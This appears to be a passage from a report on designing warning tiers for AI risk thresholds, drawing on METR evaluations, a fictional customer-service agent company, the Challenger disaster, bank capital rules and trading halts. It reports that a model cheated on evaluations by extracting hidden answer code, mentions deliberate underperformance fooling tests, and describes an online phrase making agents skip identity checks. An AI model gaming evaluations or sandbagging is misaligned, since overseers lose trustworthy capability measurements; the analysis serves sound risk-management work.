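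### Measurement error

If a test may understate the indicator, the tier has to start lower still. Suppose the true value may be up to 1.5 times the reading. The developer with a four-month doubling time must then act when the reading is 25% ÷ 1.5, or about 17%, of the red line. For the other two doubling times, with the same eight-month response, the tier drops from 45% to 30% and from 15% to 10%. An error of 1.5 times is about 0.58 of a doubling, so if the developer with the four-month doubling time ignored it, it could lose about 2.3 of the eight months it needs to respond.

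An error of 1.5 times is modest for current tests. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The new estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. The top of this interval is about four times the bottom, or two doublings, which is the same as the gap between a tier at 25% of the red line and the red line itself.

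Estimates for later models are even less certain, because few of METR's tasks are too hard for them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now describes any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

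The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. The highest and lowest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, which equals 18 months of growth if the time horizon doubles every four months.

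If the red line were at 200 hours and the warning tier started at 50, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the tier, inside it or past the red line, depending on how the evaluator scored the cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. Few developers would want to decide whether a model had crossed a red line on this basis. The case suggests that they should choose a second indicator and decide how to score cheating before they see the results.

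A developer must also decide which part of an interval to compare with the threshold. Raman and colleagues mention two options, the average estimate and the upper end of the confidence interval. The upper end is safer, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. With METR's old tasks, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. After METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate. If a tier depended on the upper end and the doubling time was four months, the better test would let the developer start its response almost four months later with the same protection. The new interval is still far from exact, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

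### Jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but developers release models one at a time, and each may be much more capable than the last. If an indicator is just below a tier set at 25% of the red line and the next model is more than four times as capable, the indicator passes the tier and the red line at once, leaving no warning time.

A smaller jump can also leave too little time to respond. Suppose the indicator is at 24% of the red line for one model and doubles to 48%, inside the warning tier, for its successor. Even if the developer tests the successor at once, a doubling time of four months leaves about 4.2 months before the indicator reaches the red line, but evaluation, decision and installation take six months. To allow for a doubling in one step, the developer would have to start the tier at about 18% of the red line, even if it tested every new model immediately.

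A doubling in one step is plausible. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He adds that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real, because the interval is so wide. A developer has to choose a response before it knows whether the jump was an artefact.

Developers can make jumps smaller. Barrett and colleagues list "incremental scale-up" among the controls that developers should use as appropriate. A developer that increases model size in smaller steps, and tests after each one, is less likely to skip a tier. Tests during training have a similar effect, because they divide one large jump between finished models into several smaller ones.

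### False alarms

The calculations so far all support a lower tier. A lower tier catches more dangers, but it also produces more false alarms, particularly when dangers are rare.

Consider 1,000 test results from many models and several dangerous capabilities. In 50 of these cases, the capability really will reach its red line within eight months. Suppose the tier catches 90% of the genuine cases, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It produces 45 genuine alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of the alarms are genuine. Now the developer lowers the tier, and it catches 98% of the genuine cases but wrongly flags 30% of the others:

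| | Higher tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alarms | 45 | 49 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 32% | 15% |

The lower tier catches four more genuine cases and adds 190 false alarms, or about 48 for each extra case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the response to a warning. With the rowing club's costs, preparing paid off if more than 1.25% of warnings were genuine, so even the lower tier would easily be worthwhile. If each warning stopped a training run, the same tier might be too expensive to keep.

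False alarms also lead people to stop paying attention to alarms, an effect this calculation leaves out. EEMUA 191 rates a long-run average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for a control-room operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. AI developers get far fewer alarms than this, but each one takes up much more of their staff's time.

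A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Raman and colleagues pass on a recommendation to start with public benchmarks, which are quick and cheap, and follow up worrying scores with red teams, experts who probe the model intensively. If the follow-up confirms 95% of the genuine cases and 5% of the false ones, the lower tier's 334 alarms fall to about 61, of which 77% are genuine. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and a model that deliberately underperforms might fool both.

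The second test also takes time. If it adds a month to the response, R rises from eight months to nine, and the tier has to move from 25% to 21% of the red line. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, but in this example the second test removes far more than the move is likely to add. The developer can avoid part of the delay by starting its cheapest preparations after the first test and leaving the expensive ones until after the second.

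### How many tiers are useful

The number of tiers should depend on how many different responses the organisation has and how long each one takes. Dividing the scale into equal parts would ignore both. The imaginary developer's full response takes eight months, including the gap between tests and the four months of installing safeguards, so the tier that triggers it should sit at 25% of the red line. If the developer could restrict outside access to a model within four months, including the time for testing and decisions, a second tier could start at 50%. A third tier at 75% would be useful only for a response that took less than about 1.7 months in total, which is not possible for a developer that tests every two months.

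Measurement error also limits how close together the tiers can be. If a reading may be 1.5 times too high or too low, two readings of the same model can differ by a factor of 2.25. Tiers at 25% and 50% are only a factor of 2 apart, so the developer cannot reliably tell which one a model has reached. If readings were off by at most 1.2 times in either direction, two of them would differ by a factor of at most 1.44, and the developer could use both tiers with some confidence. Until its tests are that accurate, the developer would do better to merge the tiers and start both responses at 25%.

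A model with readings near a threshold can also move in and out of a tier. Process engineers prevent this with a deadband, where an alarm comes on at one value and clears only at a lower one. A developer could similarly place a model in the tier at a reading of 25% and remove it only when the reading fell below 17%, which allows for an error of a factor of 1.5. That margin would not have covered the 57% fall in the estimate for one version of GPT-4 when METR changed its tasks. After a change to the test itself, the developer should therefore measure the old models again before moving any of them to a lower tier.

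## What has to happen when a tier is reached?

After setting its thresholds, an organisation must decide what happens when an indicator crosses one. Staff need to know whom to tell, who decides, what the response is and how soon to complete it. They also need to know what evidence would justify a return to the lower tier.

### From a tolerance to a working tier

An imaginary company has AI agents that answer questions, issue refunds and change account details in about 10,000 conversations a day. The company will accept no more than a 1% chance per year that the agents cause its customers over £1 million in losses. Nobody can measure that chance from day to day, so the company needs a risk indicator.

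Complaints arrive too late, because a customer whose refund went to a stranger may not notice for months. A better indicator is the number of unauthorised actions per 10,000 conversations, since a program can check every refund and account change against the company's policy overnight. Checking a small sample by hand would not be enough, because if the true rate were 5 per 10,000, staff who read 1,000 conversations a day would find nothing wrong on about 61% of days.

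The trigger value has to leave enough time to respond. If the company sets it at 5 per 10,000 and the usual rate is about 1, chance alone will produce a count that high only once or twice a year.

Next, the company has to decide who is responsible. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that a senior manager own each risk. A chief risk officer should advise and challenge the owners without owning any risks, because managers who take these decisions alone tend to give in to deadlines. NIST's framework also has a subcategory, Manage 2.4, on assigning responsibility for deactivating a system that does not behave as intended. Barrett and colleagues list it among the places to find risk-reduction controls. The company might let any engineer on duty move the agents to a stricter tier, but let only someone with no sales target move them to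 a less strict one.

The response must be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "have staff approve every refund above £50 from tomorrow morning" rather than "increase vigilance". Caputo and colleagues distinguish measures that apply to every system in a tier from measures that reduce a system's risk enough to move it to a lower tier. For example, taking away the agents' power to issue refunds reduces the risk, but telling the risk owner does not.

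Campos and colleagues suggest keeping all this in a risk register open to every employee. For each risk, the register would list the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators, and a plan with dates and resources.

### Returning to the lower tier

The company needs a deadband, as on a process alarm, so that its agents leave a tier at a lower value than the one at which they entered it. Suppose the true rate of unauthorised actions has settled at 5 per 10,000. The daily count will still vary, and will be 5 or more on about 56% of days. If 5 were both the trigger and the return value, the agents would enter or leave the tier about 14 times in 30 days. Staff would keep setting up and removing extra checks, and some would soon stop bothering.

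A return value of 2 helps, although counts of 2 or fewer still occur by chance about one day in eight. If the company also averages the count over seven days, it is very unlikely to see an average of 2 or less unless the true rate has fallen. The extra checks then continue for about a week after the problem has gone, which is reasonable when they need few resources.

A low reading alone is not enough to justify a return to a lower tier, because the people exploiting a weakness may have paused. The company should also find and repair the cause. Developers should be even more cautious with capability tests. As Caputo and colleagues note, such a test shows only the least that a model can do, so a model that reaches a threshold in one test and misses it in the next has probably not lost the capability. A developer should normally move the model to a lower tier only if better safeguards have reduced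 the risk or the first result was a mistake.

The table gives a full scheme for the imaginary company, with invented thresholds and deadlines. For the second indicator, the company sends its agents 1,000 planted requests each week that they should refuse, and records how many its safeguards block. If the two indicators point to different tiers, the stricter tier applies.

| Tier | Unauthorised actions per 10,000 conversations (invented) | Planted requests blocked (invented) | Response and deadline | Who decides | Evidence needed to move to a less strict tier |
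|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under 5 | 98% or more | Report both figures weekly | Agent team | None |
| Watch | 5 to under 20 | 95% to under 98% | Tell the risk owner the same day; have staff approve refunds above £50 from the next morning; find the cause within five working days | Risk owner | Seven-day average of 2 or less, 98% blocked, cause repaired |
| Restrict | 20 to under 50 | 90% to under 95% | Within an hour, let agents only propose refunds and account changes, and have staff approve each one | Head of operations | Fourteen-day average of 10 or less, 95% blocked in two tests running, repair tested |
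| Stop | 50 or more | Under 90% | Switch the agents off at once and send customers to staff | Any engineer on duty can stop them; only the board's risk committee can restart them | An outside reviewer confirms the repair; agents restart in the restrict tier |

Suppose someone posts a phrase online that makes the agents skip their identity check. Tuesday's count is 12, so the risk owner is told and the larger refunds start to need staff approval. Wednesday's count is 27, and within an hour of that result the agents can only propose actions. An hour would be too long for agents that could do serious damage in seconds. Engineers block the phrase on Friday, but the restrictions stay in place for at least two weeks.

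In the restrict tier, the company has to count proposed unauthorised actions, because staff now stop most of them before they happen. A count of completed actions alone would fall almost to zero even if nobody had repaired the fault. The company would then lift the restriction, and the problem would return the next day.

### Pairing risks with safeguards

The table has two indicators because the risk depends on the safeguards as well as on what the agents try to do. Campos and colleagues build their framework around this pairing. They match each "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a dangerous task, with a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work, and each indicator has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they cannot, the developer must pause development until they do.

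Their fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking ability. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain level 3 on a scale of protection against theft of the model. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The original refers to damages "below $500M", presumably a slip.)

Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose that criminals who stole a model scoring 60% would have a 10% chance of causing that much damage. To keep the risk below 1%, the developer must keep the yearly chance of theft below 10%, because 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If level 3 security keeps that chance to 8%, the risk is 0.8% and the developer may proceed.

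Now suppose the next model scores 80% and thieves would have a 25% chance of causing the damage. With the same security, the risk is 0.25 × 0.08 = 2%, twice the tolerance. The developer must cut the chance of theft to below 4% or pause development. If it cannot improve its security, it can only build models that would give thieves less than a 12.5% chance of causing the damage. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

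Security against theft does not stop paying customers from misusing the model, so misuse needs another pair, perhaps with the monthly number of conversations in which users get round the safeguards as the control indicator. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget to divide among such risks. If the developer reserved half of its 1% tolerance for misuse by customers, the 60% model could have at most a 5% yearly chance of theft, and level 3 security would no longer be enough.

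Safeguards can also get worse while the model stays the same, for instance when someone publishes a way to bypass them. At the customer-service company, a fall in the share of planted requests blocked from 98% to 94% would put the agents in the restrict tier, even if no customer had yet exploited the weakness. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor both indicators continuously and to watch for outside changes, such as criminals using AI more.

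The weak point, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge, is that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. For very capable models, they also want positive evidence of safety, but as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide it with high confidence. Still, "reach level 3 before the model scores 60%" gives a security team a target and a deadline, unlike "improve security as capabilities grow". Since level 3 has to be working by then, the developer also needs a warning tier at a lower score.

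### How warnings lose their force

A tier can have a trigger, an owner and a return rule and still fail if people can cross it repeatedly without consequences. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The contractor Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters for NASA. Each booster joint had a rubber O-ring to keep in the hot gas and a second ring as a backup.

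According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, so any erosion was a sign that the design did not work as intended. In November 1981, on the second flight, gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. When rings eroded again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Based on that margin of less than 6%, NASA accepted erosion as a condition of flight.

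In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had passed a main ring and heated the backup. Thiokol described the condition as "not desirable" but "acceptable". Engineers then found that a main ring from an April flight had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The backup had held, but it had also eroded somewhat.

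NASA gained something close to a proper tier in July 1985, when Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had dealt with the cause or had sufficient reason to believe the problem would not occur on the coming flight. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that earlier conclusions still held.

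NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, but the Commission found that the managers at the top two levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem while it was still looking for a solution. When commissioners asked one of its engineers why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

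The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". A safe flight is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, which nobody would have knowingly accepted, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why experienced engineers still found the record reassuring. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had solved the problem. Others seemed weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers saw it as a sign of normal operation. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, which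 *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises as the gradual redefinition of an anomaly as normal.

Vaughan and the Commission disagree about how far to blame individuals. The Commission emphasised managers who did not pass information upwards, and there is direct evidence for this. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned against flying in the cold, and a Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, later testified that he had decided not to take the matter to a higher level. Vaughan argues that the organisation itself hid how serious the problem was, because senior reviewers depended on analysis from the project teams that had already judged the rings safe. There is also evidence for her view. In August 1985 NASA headquarters received a briefing that the Commission considered detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the briefing also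 advised that it was safe to continue, and flights continued.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated the strikes without enough engineering justification. This fits Vaughan's account, but the Board's findings are only partly independent support for it, because she worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote one chapter of its report.

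### Keeping a warning in force

One remedy is an automatic response, which takes effect without anyone having to decide. If the 1985 constraint had grounded the shuttle until Thiokol had a new seal, Mulloy could not have waived it, and Challenger would not have flown that January. This one failure does not show how often automatic rules succeed. They are easiest to justify when the response takes little effort and can be reversed, as in the watch tier of the customer-service company, or when people would react too slowly, as in a reactor's protection system.

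Outside review is another remedy, but NASA's experience shows that it achieves little when the reviewers are weak. According to Vaughan, NASA's internal safety staff before Challenger depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and it heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the evening before the launch.

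The Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were checking. NASA never fully tried independent review, so Columbia does not show that it fails. A company's reviewers should have a separate budget, the right to run their own tests, and a place at every meeting that could grant an exception. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. They propose internal auditors who report to a board committee, with outside auditors for technical questions.

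The remaining proposal is to record a reason for every exception. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose as they did. A record would have helped in 1986, when Challenger flew without any written waiver or even an explicit constraint. But written reasons alone had not stopped the earlier flights. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage mentioned the cold, but the one-page version at the top-level review left out temperature and called the risk acceptable.

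A recorded reason is more useful if a later measurement can prove it wrong. NASA justified flying with O-ring erosion on the grounds that the erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. If that exception had lapsed when a ring lost 0.171 inches, NASA would have needed a new justification for the next flight. It might well have found one, since Marshall blamed the damage on a leak test at too low a pressure and thought a higher pressure would fix it. Someone other than the manager who wants the exception should therefore approve it. The organisation should also count exceptions and refer a second consecutive one to a higher level.

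### What rigid rules lose

Responses that leave no room for judgement also have drawbacks. Vaughan notes that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on many parts on every mission. A rule that grounded it after any anomaly would have ended the programme or encouraged engineers to stop calling things anomalies. NASA did stop flights for faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. It struggled with ambiguous faults that the vehicle seemed to tolerate, and a rule for those has to set a limit on ambiguity.

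A fixed check can even increase the risk it is meant to control. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the booster joints to test the sealing rings, and NASA raised the pressure over time so that a bad seal would fail the test. But the air also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the joints between booster segments, engineers found only one damaged ring in the first nine flights, but after the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had damage. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. Thiokol had also changed its putty in 1983, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. Still, Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer told the Commission that they had known the test could contribute to the problem.

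Rules also cover only the problems that the people who wrote them thought of. The 1985 constraint applied to the nozzle joints, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments. There was also no rule for temperature. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage to the rings, compared with three incidents in the 20 flights at 66°F or above. On the eve of the launch, managers compared only the flights that had damage, which hid the pattern. Vaughan found that staff who had followed every procedure took this as proof that they had done everything possible for safety.

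An organisation can keep some flexibility by letting staff use their judgement to tighten restrictions, while requiring evidence to relax them. In the customer-service company, any engineer can impose a stricter tier because something looks wrong, even if both indicators are normal, but nobody can relax a tier without the evidence in the table. Moving to the stop tier still needs care, because switching off every agent could leave a customer with a stolen card waiting for hours. It is safe only if the company has enough staff ready to take over.

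Thresholds will need revision. Campos and colleagues expect developers to update their risk models and thresholds when testing reveals something unexpected. The best time to loosen a threshold is at a scheduled review, while the indicator is well below it. If the indicator has already crossed the threshold, the organisation should complete the response before debating whether to change the threshold.

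## Have warning tiers worked in other industries?

American bank regulators, stock exchanges and companies that pump fluid underground act in stages as a measured quantity approaches a level they want to avoid. The banks' capital tiers forced action too late to prevent losses. American trading halts worked roughly as planned in March 2020, while a similar Chinese scheme lasted four trading days. Traffic-light rules for earthquakes caused by pumping are limited because the earthquakes can keep growing after the company stops.

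| System | Indicator | Spacing | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks (limits as of 2011) | Capital as a share of assets | On one of four measures, 5%, 4% and 3%; on another, 2% for the lowest tier | A plan to raise capital, then tighter restrictions, then closure, usually within 90 days | 270 of the 569 banks that entered the lower tiers in 2006–2010 failed |
| US share trading (since 2012) | Fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous close | 7%, 13% and 20% | A 15-minute halt at each of the first two levels; no more trading that day at 20% | Four short halts in March 2020, and no fall to 13% |
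| Chinese share trading (January 2016) | Rise or fall in the CSI 300 index since the previous close | 5% and 7% | A 15-minute halt, then no more trading that day | Two early closures in four days, after which the regulator suspended the scheme |
| Fluid injection | Size of the earthquakes so far | Stop level up to two magnitude units below the earthquake to be avoided | Change the pumping, then stop | Larger earthquakes after the stop in a quarter of the cases studied |

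### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it had and repaid everyone it owed. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors. If a bank fails and its assets do not cover its insured deposits, a federal insurance fund pays the difference.

After the American savings and loan crisis, critics said that regulators had acted too slowly and too leniently. In 1991 Congress passed a law that requires regulators to sort banks into five capital categories and to act more strictly in each lower one. This system, called prompt corrective action, is mainly meant to protect the deposit insurance fund. After the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system's results from January 2006 to September 2010 in *Bank Regulation* (2011).

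Regulators measure capital in several ways, and the worst result decides the category. For example, a bank might pass two of the tests comfortably but still count as undercapitalised because its capital is only 3.5% of its average assets, below the 4% minimum. It must then produce a plan to restore its capital. A bank whose tangible equity, the strictest measure, falls to 2% of its assets is critically undercapitalised. Regulators must usually close it within 90 days, unless they and the insurer document a better way to limit the fund's losses.

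In the period GAO studied, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the list of problem banks at the end of the period. A further 46 had dissolved, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

Another 25 banks failed without entering the lower tiers, which allows a rough comparison. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had been through the process and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance.

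The comparison includes only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the tiers may have saved. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. A bank that survived for this reason would not be among the 569. The officials also said that the 90-day rule gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. The tiers probably did some good, but they did not achieve their main purpose.

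### Why capital warns late

A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, and the causes usually appear earlier. For example, borrowers may already be missing payments while the bank still carries most of the loan's value on its books. By the time the loss reduces its capital, the bank may be too weak to save. Nearly half of the failed banks that entered the lower tiers spent two quarters or less there before failing.

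Many banks also skipped a tier. Of the 270, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when regulators first acted under the capital rules. The regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for a decline as steep as the one in 2007 and 2008. Banks report their capital quarterly, so one bad quarter could take a bank through more than one threshold between reports.

GAO tested whether other indicators would have given earlier warning. The typical bank in its model had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. If the bank's share of bad loans rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much banks vary, that chance rose to 7.8%. A similar rise in how concentrated its lending was in a few sectors raised the chance to 3.7%. GAO then combined several indicators to estimate banks' risk of failure from early 2008 figures. The banks that later failed without entering the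 capital tiers had an average estimated risk of about 20%, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

Regulators already had early warnings of this kind. They keep watch lists of banks that need closer attention, and 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked had been on one within two years of failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing a bank did not oblige anyone to act. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% for later failures.

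US regulators therefore had to respond to the late indicator but could choose whether to respond to the early one. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would require early and forceful action. Twenty years earlier, GAO's *Bank Supervision* had made a similar proposal for "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the regulators' own inspectors, also found that regulators had applied the capital rules appropriately but that the reliance on capital limited what the rules could do.

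An earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms, which GAO warned could push healthy banks into expensive and unnecessary measures. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system, but they disagreed on how. The most popular options were to adjust the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, to raise all the thresholds, and to add a trigger based on something other than capital. Raising the thresholds would give more warning only if capital had already started to fall.

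### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 involved two risks that capital ratios can miss. Federal Reserve (2023) blames the bank's leaders for failing to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk, and notes that the bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

An imaginary bank shows how such a failure can bypass the tiers. It has $100 million in assets and $7 million in capital, a ratio of 7%, well above the 5% that the top category requires on this measure. Half of its assets are bonds that it bought for $50 million. Interest rates rise, and the bonds' value falls to $44 million. Accounting rules let the bank keep them on its books at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so its reported capital does not change. Then depositors ask for their money, and the bank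 has to sell the bonds. Its capital falls to $1 million, about 1% of its remaining assets, and it drops from the top category to the bottom in a day.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). But the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, had not appreciated how serious the deficiencies were, so the bank "remained well-rated", as PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports. The Federal Reserve also concluded that its supervisors did not do enough about the weaknesses they had identified. Twelve years earlier, GAO had criticised the same failure to follow warnings with sufficient action. A rule requiring a set response once a bank had a certain number of open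 warnings might have forced supervisors to act, although a bank could avoid triggering it by fixing its easiest problems first.

### Trading halts in the United States

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A halt gives traders time to gather information and buyers time to come forward. The main account of how the halts have performed is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body wrote it with advisers from large trading firms, so they were reviewing their own rules.

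US stock exchanges went through four sets of thresholds for halting trading to reach the present ones. In 1988 they set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but on 27 October of that year a fall of 350 points, only 4.54%, still stopped trading for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points within 24 minutes, which closed the market for the rest of the day.

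Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that the market had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. They also suspected that the second trigger had added to the selling, because it was close to the first and would end trading for the day.

In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, set at 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too wide in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without causing a halt. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the triggers to the present 7%, 13% and 20%, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes.

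Until March 2020 nobody had seen these levels in use. Then, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the index reached the 7% level four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

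The market kept falling after every halt, but never as far as 13%. All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but also increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen furthest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he says he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger. He thinks regulators should look for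 direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

### China's two close levels

China introduced its own trading halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash in which the CSI 300 index lost 45% in three months. A move of 5% in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would end it for the day. The two levels were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American levels.

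According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the fall reached 7% less than seven minutes later. On 7 January the fall reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, so investors had about one minute to trade between the two halts. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the regulator said the halts had amplified volatility instead of achieving the expected effect.

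The thresholds were far too close together for such a fast-moving market. Investors in Shanghai had a 15-minute pause to think, but then almost no time to act on their decisions. Chen argues that thresholds should depend on how much a market normally moves. Chinese shares move more than American ones, so China should have set its thresholds further apart than America's, but it set them closer together.

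### Whether a nearby halt attracts selling

China's experience made many people suspect a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before a halt and so cause it. Suppose a fund has to sell shares today to pay its clients. Selling immediately, in a falling market, would cost it 1% in a worse price. Waiting for buyers to return would avoid that cost, but if the market closed early, the fund couldn't sell until tomorrow, which would cost it 4%. Waiting is cheaper on average as long as the chance of an early closure is below 25%. Above that, the fund sells at once. Its selling pushes the price down, which raises the chance of a closure and leads more funds to sell.

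The strength of the effect depends on how severe the response is. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost the fund 0.2%, the fund would never pay 1% to avoid it, however likely the halt was. A brief halt should therefore attract much less selling than one that ends trading for the day. China's second level ended trading for the day, and it was only two percentage points away when the market reopened.

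The best evidence from China comes from Jian and colleagues, who studied share-index futures second by second. They found no change in ordinary price volatility or in the chance of a further fall as the index fell towards a trigger. But sudden price jumps became more likely, which made a halt more likely too. Demand to trade rose while the supply of offers stayed the same. In a comparison period without halts, the index moved far enough to have triggered one, but its distance from the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison matters because the day's loss grows as the index nears a trigger, and the loss itself could cause some of the disorder. However, the scheme lasted only four days, and trading conditions on those days were unusual.

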